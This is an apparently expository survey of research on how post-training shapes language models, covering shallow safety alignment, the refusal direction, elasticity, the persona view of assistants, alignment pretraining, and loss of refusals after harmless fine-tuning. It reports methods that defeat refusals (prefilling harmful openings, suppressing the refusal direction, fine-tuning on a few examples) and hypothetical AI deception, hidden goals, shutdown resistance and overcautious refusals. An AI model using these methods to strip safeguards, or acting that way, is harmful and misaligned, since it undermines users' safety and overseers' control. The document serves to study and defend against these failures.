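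A small change to the start of a model's reply can have a large effect because the opening largely determines the rest. Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model began its reply to 96.1% of the harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Its base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When researchers started the base model's replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", that rate fell to 2.1%. The base model had already learned from ordinary text how refusals continue, so safety training needed to teach it little more than when to start refusing.

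If a reply does not open with a refusal, the chat model behaves much more like its base model. In the tests, the rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50% as replies were started with longer pieces of a harmful answer. A model's earlier tokens are part of its input, so a refusal rate measured on fresh requests does not cover replies that have already begun this way.

Qi and colleagues attribute the gap to the training examples. People who write demonstrations rarely start a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own replies, and once nearly all of these open with a refusal, training rarely includes replies that start harmfully. Qi and colleagues added examples that start harmfully and then refuse, which changed the model's predictions at later tokens and often made its refusals more robust.

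### Why later tokens change less

A text usually becomes easier to predict once its direction is clear. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) used this to derive shallow alignment mathematically in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. They assume that for any small number ε, every refusal and every harmful answer has a position after which the base model gives each actual next token a probability above 1 − ε.

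Tokens that the model already predicts well have little effect on training. The model gives each possible token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If the correct token has probability p, the slope of the log loss with respect to its score is −(1 − p). Suppose the base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.05 and a later word 0.98. The size of the slope is 0.95 for the first word and 0.02 for the later one, so training pushes the first word's score up almost 50 times as hard.

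The theorem extends this to the whole model. If the scores change at a rate of at most C as the weights change, the probabilities at late positions change at a rate below C√(2ε). One small training step therefore leaves the later predictions close to the base model's, so the assumption still roughly holds and the argument can be repeated for the next step. The result applies to supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation.

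The assumption is much stronger than the evidence for it. Lyu and colleagues measured the next-token probabilities of two Llama base models on 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. The probabilities rose sharply after the opening, but the researchers describe values of around 0.5 as already high for ordinary language and say the result supports a "soft" version of the assumption. With ε = 0.5, the bound is C, which would hold for any predictions. The mechanism could still operate in a weaker form, since a probability of 0.5 halves the slope compared with a word given a probability near zero.

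The theorem also limits the size of the training steps, so the weights cannot move far, and assumes that this limited training is enough to change the opening. It therefore offers a plausible reason for shallow alignment but does not prove that safety training must be shallow. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) gives a related explanation, in which early tokens receive stronger training signals because fewer computation steps separate them from the loss.

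Two recent methods suggest that developers can avoid the pattern. *ShallowDefend* (2026), which still describes current safety training as shallow, has the model assess a conversation before it decides how to respond. The effect of training was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and then faded. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains models to reason about safety and reports that their predictions differ greatly from the base model's throughout the reasoning and final answer, but only slightly on general prompts. A large difference shows only that the predictions changed, so a separate test is needed to determine whether the model is safer.

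### The refusal direction

Researchers have also looked for refusal inside the model. At each layer, a language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called its activations, x. A direction, r, is a particular pattern across those numbers, and its strength is the dot product r · x, which is high when the activations match the pattern.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and found a direction in each model's activations that controls refusal. Suppressing this direction made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests, while strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one model declined to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

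Changing the direction changed the behaviour, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. The result shows that safety training had left these models able to give harmful answers, and that their refusals depended heavily on a narrow internal signal. It does not show that the models' entire understanding of harm lies along one direction. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, describes work by Zhao and colleagues that found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, so a model may still represent a request as harmful when something has stopped it from refusing.

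More than one direction in a model's activations controls refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found regions with up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the directions for 11 kinds of refusal. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was typically between 0.4 and 0.6. Yet strengthening any of them had much the same effect, making models refuse more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. The different kinds of refusal therefore seem to have a common core.

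Base models already refuse some harmful requests, but post-training does more than strengthen this tendency. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that post-training changes the refusal direction, and that the base model's direction has only a limited effect on the post-trained model. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) caution that the idea that safety training changes outputs without fully changing internal representations is still a hypothesis, tied to particular models and interventions.

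### Elasticity

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes that fine-tuned models tend to spring back towards their pretraining, a tendency it calls elasticity and derives from data compression. A good predictor can compress text by giving likely text a short code. Text with a probability of 1/8 needs three binary digits, and in general text with probability p needs −log₂ p. Training a model to lower its log loss therefore also trains it to compress its data.

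Their theory treats pretraining, alignment and later fine-tuning data as one pool that a model of limited size has to compress. Most of the pool is pretraining text, so fitting that text well does the most to reduce the total compressed length. Let k be the size of the pretraining dataset divided by the size of the alignment dataset. Under the theorem, when a small amount of new data is added, the model's fit to the alignment data worsens about k times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data.

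As a simple illustration, 100 contrary examples would make up about 9% of the total if added to 1,000 alignment examples, but only 0.01% if added to a million pretraining examples.

Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches both, but the stiffer spring stretches less. In their analogy, the size of a dataset is the stiffness, and the change in KL divergence between the model and that dataset is the stretch:

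F ∝ |Dᵢ| × ΔKLᵢ

The ratio of pretraining data to fine-tuning data, k, can be very large. Some of the experiments took TinyLlama, a small open model, after up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining and fine-tuned it on 1,000 to 10,000 examples. At 200 tokens per example, even the largest fine-tuning set has only 2 million tokens, so k is 1.5 million for the model pretrained on 3 trillion.

To test whether models resist alignment, one study fine-tuned three Llama models and saved each at three stages. It then trained earlier versions on the outputs of later ones, and later versions on the outputs of earlier ones. In all 27 comparisons, training back towards an earlier version gave a lower loss than training forward towards a later one. The gap was sometimes clear (0.159 against 0.202) and sometimes negligible (0.1719 against 0.1721). A lower loss may also mean that the earlier versions' outputs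 were easier to predict, so this is weak evidence for a pull towards pretraining.

The test for rebound is more informative. Ji and colleagues trained models on different numbers of positive film reviews or safe replies, then on a smaller number of negative reviews or unsafe replies. Models trained on more of the positive reviews or safe replies started the second stage with better scores, but their scores fell faster before levelling off. The initial drop was faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining, as the theory predicts.

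The theory's weak point is that it treats all the data as one pool, although a model sees alignment data last. If 2 million tokens counted only in proportion to their share of 3 trillion, fine-tuning would hardly change the model. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that they had to assume a particular statistical distribution for the data and that they did not test elasticity throughout pretraining and alignment.

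Dataset size is not the only factor. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) compares models that saw the same amount of misaligned text in pretraining, but on different schedules. After fine-tuning on aligned examples, all the models wrote well-aligned text when generating freely, but under targeted prompts, misaligned completions remained more likely with one schedule than with another. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), pretraining on text chosen to encourage good behaviour did not protect models from later harmful fine-tuning, although one might expect it to if models simply reverted to their pretraining.

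### Traces of earlier fine-tuning

If reversing fine-tuning returned a model to its pretrained state, no effects of the fine-tuning should remain. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) tested this with models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model towards some behaviour, such as giving safe replies, and then trained it in the opposite direction until its score returned to the starting level. They then measured the probability it gave to the text from the first stage.

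The models never returned to their original predictions. In one run with safe replies, the base model's average log probability was −1.376 per token, a typical probability of 25%. After 128 steps of safety training and a full reversal of the behaviour, it was −1.152, or 32%. After 1,024 steps and a reversal, it was −1.041, or 35%. Longer first-stage training left a larger trace in the safety and film-review experiments, but the results for models trained on bad advice were noisier.

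Models with more first-stage training also relearned both good and bad behaviour faster when trained again on the same kind of data. A model that had learned to give harmful advice and then been corrected could quickly return to giving it, even though its score had looked normal after the correction.

Some of the trace may be harmless. Training a model on negative film reviews need not make it forget what film reviews look like in general, and a model can keep the format and style of safe replies after its replies stop being safe. Huang and colleagues accept that their results are compatible with elasticity, a pull towards pretraining, but that pull alone does not explain why the remaining difference depends on the length of earlier fine-tuning.

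They also found that rebound works in both directions. Models trained on bad advice returned to normal after only a few steps on good advice, so safe behaviour is not the only kind that is easily undone. In their theory, part of the rebound depends on how narrow the model's range of replies is. In the simplest case, they measure narrowness by summing the squared probabilities of the possible replies. The sum is 1 for a model that always refuses in the same words and 0.1 for one that is equally likely to give any of ten refusals.

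To test this, they trained models on four sets of safe replies, ranging from one fixed sentence to replies in ten different styles. Models trained on narrower sets reached lower safety scores and lost their safety faster in later training. This suggests that developers can make safety training more durable by varying the examples, without matching the size of the pretraining data. The theory covers only supervised fine-tuning with limited data, and the experiments test its predictions but do not measure its forces directly.

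### What assistants lose as predictors

Post-training can also make a model worse at predicting text, the ability that base training was meant to produce. Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, compared base models from the Llama 2 and OLMo families with assistants made by training those models on human preferences. The assistants were worse at predicting web pages, scientific papers, news, and even the kind of conversations that assistants are trained to have.

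The difference remained after the researchers further trained both kinds of model on the text the models had to predict. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that post-training always changes a model only superficially, because a little more training should then have restored the old ability. Li and colleagues conclude only that the ability is not trivial to recover, and they do not rule out that the information is still in the weights.

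Researchers suggest that assistants become worse at predicting text because they implicitly plan their answers. When an assistant continued its own text, its most likely next token had an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for a base model. The researchers also collected 100 answers to each of 80 prompts. For a typical prompt, the most common run of ten tokens appeared in 60% of the assistant's answers. These repeated phrases may work as an outline that keeps a long answer coherent. An assistant benefits from making its own next words predictable, but predicting other people's writing requires allowing for many possible continuations.

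Researchers use assistants as stand-ins for people in surveys and experiments, but post-training can make models worse at predicting how people respond. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested models on nearly 26 million responses from about 208,000 participants in psychology experiments. Base models almost always predicted the responses better than their post-trained versions. The average effect was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models. But the gap grew from 0.02 in Alibaba's Qwen2 models to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even as the base models improved.

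Post-training makes language models worse at predicting some human decisions but better at predicting others. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models on human decisions in games. In games with several rounds, such as bargaining, the base model predicted people better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. In one-round games, the post-trained model was the better predictor about four times as often as the base model, and it also did better on choices between lotteries. Shapira and colleagues think post-training shifts predictions towards what people are supposed to do. That works well for simple decisions, but less well once players start to reward and punish each other for earlier moves.

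Post-training does not have to make models worse at predicting people. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a model fine-tuned on human responses from psychology experiments, and found that it predicted behaviour better even in experiments it had not been trained on. The loss therefore comes from what developers currently train assistants to do. Centaur was trained only for prediction, so it is still an open question whether one model can be both an excellent assistant and an excellent predictor.

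### What "shallow" can mean

People who call post-training shallow often mean that it changes a model's style but not its abilities, a view known as the superficial alignment hypothesis. The wrapper experiments and the work on random numbers partly support this view, but the lasting loss of predictive accuracy is evidence against it. Post-training also determines whether a model gives someone dangerous instructions, which is more than a change of style. Most of this evidence comes from fine-tuning on examples or preferences, so we can infer little from it about long training on graded tasks, which may well build new abilities.

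Post-training's change can also be shallow in the sense that it is concentrated in the first few tokens of a reply. That was true of the chat models that Qi and colleagues tested, but it depends on the training method. This kind of shallowness matters most when a new use changes how replies begin or puts unusual text in the middle of them. A model that decides later in the reply may still lose its safe behaviour just as easily in further training.

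Ease of reversal is the most important meaning for anyone who plans to train the model again, because further training can weaken safety even when the new data is harmless. But a customer who changes only the prompt doesn't change the weights, so elasticity poses no direct threat to that use. That customer needs to know whether safety training covered the new kind of input, which can't be determined from how quickly the model would change under further training.

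## The assistant as a character drawn from training text

If post-training leaves much of a text predictor in place, a chat assistant may still be predicting text, now in the form of a dialogue in which one speaker is a helpful AI. On this view, when someone asks for advice, the model predicts what that character would say next. Its behaviour on tasks it was not trained for then depends on which character it has learned to write, and on whether anything else in the model affects the output.

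### From simulators to persona selection

*Simulators* (2022), an essay published by the AI safety company Conjecture shortly before ChatGPT's release, is an early and influential statement of this idea. It compares a text predictor to the laws of physics, which govern both rocks and people without sharing people's goals. Similarly, one model can write a villain and the detective who catches him without having the aims of either. The essay calls the model a simulator and the things it produces simulacra.

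Conjecture also proposed the "prediction orthogonality thesis", that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goals, at any level of competence up to its own. Improving a model's predictions therefore doesn't ensure that its characters improve, since predicting a fool accurately means writing foolish things. A character may also vanish when the scene ends, and base training gives the model no direct incentive to prevent this.

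The essay was mainly about base models. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, applied the idea to the assistants that people use now. The three researchers, who work at Anthropic, credit earlier writers with the general idea and make two claims:

1. During pretraining, a language model learns to simulate many personas, which are characters based on real people, fictional people and AI systems.
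2. Post-training refines the model's picture of one persona, the Assistant, and users of an AI assistant are mainly interacting with that character.

A prompt alone can produce a rudimentary version of this character. In one early method, researchers gave a base model 14 sample conversations with a helpful assistant and let it continue the next one. Post-training changes the weights instead, but in this theory each training example is still evidence of what the Assistant is like. If the model learns to answer question x with y, the Assistant becomes more like a character who would say y in response to x.

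Some invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose a model gives a 90% probability to the Assistant being a careful expert, who answers badly 1% of the time, and 10% to its being a careless one, who answers badly half the time. If a bad answer then counts as evidence, the probability of the careless expert becomes

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.85

Real training changes a model more gradually. But the example shows why training on one narrow kind of bad answer might lead to bad answers on unrelated subjects, because the careless expert has other bad habits too. This effect is called emergent misalignment. Marks and colleagues think the strictest version of the theory, in which fine-tuning only updates probabilities like these, is probably too strong.

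### Evidence that the Assistant is one character among many

Assistants sometimes describe themselves as human. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our biology". A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Developers have no reason to train for this behavior, but one would expect it from a model that draws on human characters.

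Stories about AI also seem to influence the assistant's character. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding a secret goal, the model continued with "making paperclips", a stock example in writing about AI takeover.

Marks and colleagues cite an experiment that is more informative because the researchers controlled what the model learned. They trained the model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it followed this description and answered in German, although the training had included no examples of Pangolin doing so.

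Models' activations also provide evidence. Researchers can break them down into features, which are patterns that tend to go with particular concepts. Tools built to find features in a base model usually work on its post-trained version too. Some features are active when people in ordinary text are sarcastic or sycophantic, and strengthening those features makes the Assistant behave the same way.

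Another study found a direction in models' activations that tracks how much a character resembles an assistant. The same direction exists in the base models, where it seems to represent helpful human characters. When researchers shifted the activations away from the assistant end, the models appeared to stop identifying as AI assistants.

Some features appear only after post-training, including ones related to refusal. They made up less than 1% of the total in one study, but current tools may be better at finding reused features than new ones. The behavioural evidence is harder to weigh. Assistants make some mistakes that few people would make, such as saying that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Marks and colleagues attribute these to the limits of the model writing the character, just as a novelist who is bad at chemistry will write a bad chemist. That is plausible, but if human-like behaviour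 supports the theory and strange behaviour counts as poor execution, observing an assistant's behaviour can do little to refute it.

### What might be behind the character

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the character explains, and describe a range of possibilities. At one end, the model is neutral and runs the Assistant much as an operating system runs a program, so any pursuit of goals comes from the character. In that case, developers would make an assistant safe mostly by giving the character good intentions, which they could do partly by choosing the model's training text. Auditors could look inside the model for familiar traits such as deceit or resentment, using examples from human writing to recognise them.

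The "shoggoth", named after a monster from horror fiction, is at the other end. In this case, the model has its own aims and plays the Assistant to serve them. Testing the character would reveal little about what the model would do once the act stopped being useful. Repurposing the model would be especially risky, since a new use might be the first in which it could serve its aims better by dropping the act.

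A third possibility is that post-training creates a simple mechanism for switching between characters. Suppose a model can write Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers then train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to write an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. Bob would be truthful in saying he doesn't know, so an auditor looking for a dishonest character would find none, even though the system as a whole misleads its users.

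Tests without the usual chat formatting give mixed evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 continued "Please write me a poem about cats" as though it were part of a programming file, which is typical of a base model and shows no sign of a hidden agent with consistent goals. But when Claude Sonnet 4.5 received the start of a list of instructions for making anthrax, it always changed the subject, whereas a purely neutral predictor would have continued the list.

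Training may favour reusing existing characters because this is easier than learning to pursue goals from scratch. But learning from scratch is possible, as game-playing programs have reached superhuman skill at chess and Go through reinforcement learning with no human games to imitate. Marks and colleagues therefore expect that much longer post-training will give models more opportunity to develop aims that belong to no character. However, they had not noticed their theory becoming less useful during 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training.

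Even if the theory holds, the character may not stay good as models become more capable. *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a sceptical response, argues that a persona like Claude's would not grow into a superintelligence with the values humans would eventually reach, because nobody knows how to make training work like human development.

### Predicting the user's coin flip

If the Assistant is only a character, its preferences should affect its own lines and not those of the user. Marks and colleagues tested this with a message in which a coin flip decides which of two tasks the user offers. Heads means calculating a dice probability, and tails means writing a program to help poison a city's water supply. The text stops just before the user reports the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, its base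 model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, repeated the test on three families of open models. The study paired ten harmless tasks with ten harmful ones and wrote each pair in four ways, varying which task came first and which side of the coin went with it. This gave 400 prompts and cancelled out any general preference for the word "heads" or for the first task. The bias is the average of

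P(harmless outcome) − P(harmful outcome)

counting only the probability that the model gives to the two sides of the coin. It is 0 for a fair coin and 1 if the model always predicts the harmless task.

| Post-trained model | Parameters | Bias | Average probability of the harmless outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 0.078 | 54% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 0.235 | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion | 0.662 | 83% |
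| Qwen 2.5 | 32 billion | 0.584 | 79% |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 0.257 | 63% |
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 0.577 | 79% |

The base models showed almost no bias at any size, apart from a mild one in the largest Qwen model. Among post-trained models, the bias generally grew with size, though unevenly, for example in the Qwen models. One small Gemma model had a slight bias towards the harmful task.

This is surprising because standard post-training computes the loss only on the assistant's words and uses the user's words as context. If the character affected only its own turns, the prediction of the coin would not change. Models might have learned something about users indirectly, but safety training contains many harmful requests, which should make a harmful outcome seem more likely. Nguyen also asked six of the models which task they would prefer to do. The harmful tasks that a model rejected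 most strongly tended to shift its prediction of the coin the most (correlation 0.62).

Olmo 3's open training record helps locate the cause of the bias. In the Instruct version, the bias was absent after supervised fine-tuning and rose sharply after preference tuning on ranked chat answers. It never appeared in the reasoning version, where preference tuning used rankings of reasoning quality. So the bias seems to come from training on how an assistant should behave, and post-training does not always produce it.

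Nguyen offers two explanations for the bias and can't yet distinguish between them. The Assistant's traits may affect how the model represents other speakers, in which case the predictor itself could still be neutral, or post-training may have biased the predictor. Either way, the bias is towards what the Assistant prefers, so it isn't evidence of separate aims behind the character.

The prompts were artificial, and Nguyen did not test whether the bias extends to events unrelated to the assistant. If it does, a company that uses an assistant to simulate its customers could get simulated customers who behave the way the assistant prefers. That would fit the evidence that post-training often makes models worse at predicting people.

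### Changing what the training text says about AI

If assistants draw on characters in their training text, developers could try to improve the characters. *Alignment Pretraining* describes a direct test. The researchers trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, first on about 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality data. This second stage, between the main pretraining and post-training, is known as midtraining. Only the material about AI differed:

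- The first model had ordinary text, including whatever people had written about AI.
- For the second, a filter removed most documents about AI, from news about AI companies to stories featuring HAL 9000. It removed 9.3% of the web text, and the researchers filled the gap by repeating other documents.
- The third had ordinary text plus synthetic documents in which AI systems behave badly, amounting to about 1% of the total.
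- The fourth had ordinary text plus the same proportion of documents in which AI systems face similar temptations and behave well.

The researchers then gave each model 4,174 questions with two possible actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make the successor faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The researchers based 2,671 of the questions on articles and podcasts about AI safety and the rest on a textbook. The synthetic documents covered only the questions based on articles and podcasts, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question.

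All four models then went through the same post-training, with supervised fine-tuning followed by preference tuning. The table gives the share of questions on which each model chose the misaligned action. The last column shows the results with a prompt that tells the model it is a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

| Text about AI | Base model, textbook questions | Base model, article questions | After post-training, article questions | After post-training, with the prompt |
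|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.6% | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| Filtered out | 21.7% | 30.9% | 30.8% | 27.7% |
| Bad behaviour added | 40.1% | 50.8% | 26.9% | 20.9% |
| Good behaviour added | 5.9% | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The effect also carried over to the textbook questions, so the model had learned more than the answers to particular scenarios.

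Bad examples made the base model somewhat worse on the article questions, but after post-training it did better than the model trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. When they added such documents only during midtraining, the rate was 67.2% before post-training and 44.6% after. Text about misbehaving AI can therefore have a lasting effect, but the size of that effect depends on when the model sees the text.

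The model trained on good examples got slightly worse after post-training, going from 9.2% to 13.2%. The researchers attribute this to a mismatch between the post-training safety data, which was mostly about refusing toxic or dangerous requests, and the test, which was about deception and the pursuit of power.

They next fine-tuned the post-trained models on 728 million tokens of Python code and multiple-choice questions. The rates generally stayed where post-training had left them. Elasticity, the proposed tendency of models to spring back towards their pretraining, would predict a return to the base models' rates. The model with ordinary text is the more useful test of this, since a return would have raised its rate from about 35% towards 45%. For the model with good examples, a return would have been a small improvement. The experiment covered only one kind of harmless training.

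The added documents lowered the average score on seven standard tests from 49% to 45% when the researchers used the good examples throughout training, and to 47% when they added them late. The largest drops were from 85% to 74% on easy science questions and from 66% to 55% on everyday physics. Some of this may be chance, because there was only one training run per mixture.

A larger concern is that the synthetic documents closely resembled the test. Public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind AI companion worked far less well than the targeted documents. The researchers suggest that this is because most of the text in a story is about other things, or because small models cannot generalise from gentle fiction to high-stakes decisions. The test also measured only which action a model picked from a list, and the models were too small to test as agents.

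### When to add the safety data

If developers could add such data at the end, they could improve an existing base model without starting again. In *Alignment Pretraining*, adding good examples only in a final billion tokens gave a misalignment rate of 15.2% after post-training, close to the 13.2% from adding them throughout. Adding them during midtraining gave 24.2%, so adding them later was not consistently better or worse.

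Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens and varied when safety data was introduced. This data consisted of harmful documents rewritten to explain the danger, examples of refusals, and, in some runs, unsafe text with a marker inserted. The models began to receive it at the start of training, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. They saw only safe text until the safety data was introduced, or throughout training if it never was.

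The best time to start adding safety data depended on how the software picked tokens. With ordinary sampling, starting after 20% or 60% of training gave the safest base models, and the model trained only on safe text was the least safe. After fine-tuning on mathematics problems, starting at around 20% worked best. But when the software searched over several continuations and dropped those likely to lead to the unsafe marker, starting from the beginning was generally best. Starting earlier also means more safety data in total, which complicates the comparison, although more data did not consistently make the models safer.

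Timing may also matter more for some properties than for others. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short first-person comments into about a tenth of their pretraining documents. The comments were written as if the future assistant were judging the preceding text by a written set of principles. They trained one model with the comments throughout pretraining and another with the same comments only at the end.

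The early model made better choices in moral dilemmas that its training had not targeted. Its lead over the late model was about 4 percentage points when both had 1.7 billion parameters, and 19 points when both had 3 billion parameters and five times as much training text. The late model was at least as good at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. The early model's advantage in the dilemmas also depended on post-training with answers written in the same voice, and was much smaller after post-training with ordinary chat answers.

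Minder and colleagues then trained the assistants on chemistry lessons. The success rate of direct harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and starting early gave no clear protection against them, although the early model still did better on the dilemmas. Mixing 3,000 of the earlier safety examples into the 60,000 chemistry examples brought the success rate back to about 2%.

### A better starting point

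These methods narrow but don't remove the gap between the training objective and the deployed use. Suppose 1,000 documents describe an AI that is about to be shut down, and in 450 of them it resists. The best prediction is that an AI resists 45% of the time. If a developer adds 4,000 documents in which the AI cooperates, this falls to 9%. The model is still learning to minimise log loss by predicting what AIs in its training text do, but the developer has changed the text so that the most probable behaviour is also the desired one, at least in situations like those in the documents.

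Developers also can't solve the problem by removing everything harmful from the training text. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) built an artificial world of drugs and their effects. They removed all the text that answered how to cause a given harm, but kept statements of side effects, such as that drug B leads to heart failure. Models still worked backwards from these statements to answer harmful questions in 30.6% of cases when the researchers started the reply for them, and in 43.2% after harmless fine-tuning. Removing the side-effect statements as well nearly eliminated the problem, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%.

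Later training can also override a character that a model learned from documents. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested this on models with up to 110 billion parameters, using an invented shipping office where a dispatcher could assign each job by following a charter of fairness rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. The researchers trained the largest model on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and then on 8,192 examples in which both approaches led to the same choice. When the two approaches conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

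They then changed 164 of the examples (2%) to favour the cheapest crew over the charter and repeated the fine-tuning. This model followed the charter only 13% of the time.

The documents also gave limited help with rules that the fine-tuning examples never demonstrated. Even when every example followed the charter, the largest model followed two such rules only 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had not been trained on documents about the charter. Baines and colleagues also cite an OpenAI study in which the effects of midtraining tended to disappear when models were post-trained for reasoning. Their own experiments used a simple fictional task, mostly with one run per condition. AI companies may have better methods.

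The conflicting examples changed the model's behavior much more than its stated principles. In ordinary chat, the model that followed the charter 13% of the time described and endorsed it about as often as the model that followed it 90% of the time. A developer who only asked the models about their principles would have missed the difference.

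## Fine-tuning an assistant for another job

The examples that led Baines and colleagues' dispatcher to act against its charter directly contradicted that charter. An assistant can also lose safe behaviour when fine-tuned on data that doesn't conflict with that behaviour. Companies often fine-tune a finished assistant on their own records to improve it at one job, such as answering customers or filling in web forms, and may assume that it will still refuse the same requests.

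### Harmless data and lost refusals

Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning a model on as few as ten examples could compromise its safety. They also found that fine-tuning on harmless data could unintentionally weaken safety.

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two open assistants on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers. They then gave the assistants harmful requests and had another model judge the replies. The share of requests that received an unsafe reply rose from 6.2% to 75.4% for Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and from 7.3% to 63.6% for Qwen 2.5 (7 billion). Extra safety training beforehand did not prevent this. Versions of Llama that had trained on 256 or about 10,000 additional refusals gave no unsafe replies at first, but after fine-tuning on the same 100 examples they gave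 unsafe replies to 85.7% and 59.6% of requests, respectively.

These figures are probably near the high end. With 100 examples from Dolly, another harmless collection, Guo and colleagues got rates of 66.9% for Llama and 73.6% for Qwen. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, trained the same two models on 3,000 randomly chosen Dolly examples, at a lower learning rate and with a different set of harmful requests. Their rates were only 9.8% and 12.7%, up from 3.2% and 2.1% before training. Guo and colleagues' training also weakened other abilities. Llama's score on a broad knowledge test fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after the 100 Alpaca examples.

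### Why refusals break and come back

A common explanation is that a few of the harmless examples push the weights in a direction that undoes safety training. Guo and colleagues tested this by using two existing methods to pick the 100 examples least likely to do so. After fine-tuning on them, Llama still gave unsafe replies to 52.7% of requests with one method and 66.7% with the other, compared with 76.2% for random examples. Avoiding the conflicting examples reduced the damage but did not prevent most of it.

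Guo and colleagues propose instead that the fine-tuned model still represents a request as harmful but no longer turns this into a refusal. To locate the change, they measured how sensitive refusals are to small changes in the weights. Let g be the gradient of the log probability of a refusal, which gives its rate of change with respect to each weight. The sharpness of one part of the model is

S = max E[ (v · g)² ]

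where the average is over harmful requests and the maximum is over all directions v of length 1. When S is high, a small step in the worst direction changes the probability of refusing a great deal. After training on 100 harmless examples, S rose 11-fold in one component of the last layer. The same measure for correct answers to science questions rose only 1.2-fold.

The rise in sharpness could be a result of lost refusals rather than their cause. The gradient for a word with probability p is roughly proportional to 1 − p, so S grows with (1 − p)², and a fall in p from 0.99 to 0.97 would by itself multiply S by nine. However, this does not explain why sharpness rose only in the last layers and kept falling in the middle ones.

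In another test, the researchers copied the last layer's activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one at the start of the reply. This restored 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusing over complying, but a large effect was likely because the last layer's activations almost completely determine the next word. A more informative finding is that the signal for refusing still grew stronger through the fine-tuned model's later layers, although the signal for complying rose earlier and higher.

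The damage was also easy to reverse. Ten safety examples brought the rate of unsafe replies back to zero after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. Starting the reply with "I'm sorry" cut the rate from 85.7% to 34.9% in the version of Llama with 256 extra refusals, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with 10,000. Guo and colleagues take these results as evidence that the model's knowledge of harm survived. The "I'm sorry" result is weak evidence for that, since even a base model tends to continue a refusal once the reply starts with one.

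Developers can prevent some of the loss of safety, for example by using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. With LoRA, Llama's rate of unsafe replies was 2.4% after training on 100 harmless examples and 44.8% after 5,000. Qwen's rate was 4.5% after 100 examples and 9.1% after 5,000.

Bach and colleagues suggest leaving out examples with a large gradient, which would change the weights most. These are often questions with very short answers, where an assistant would normally write more. When they trained Qwen on examples with middling gradients, the rate was 5.8%, less than half the rate for random examples. A developer can also mix safety examples into the new data, which worked well in Minder and colleagues' experiment with chemistry lessons.

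All of these results come from models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the largest current assistants may be sturdier.

### Training an assistant to act

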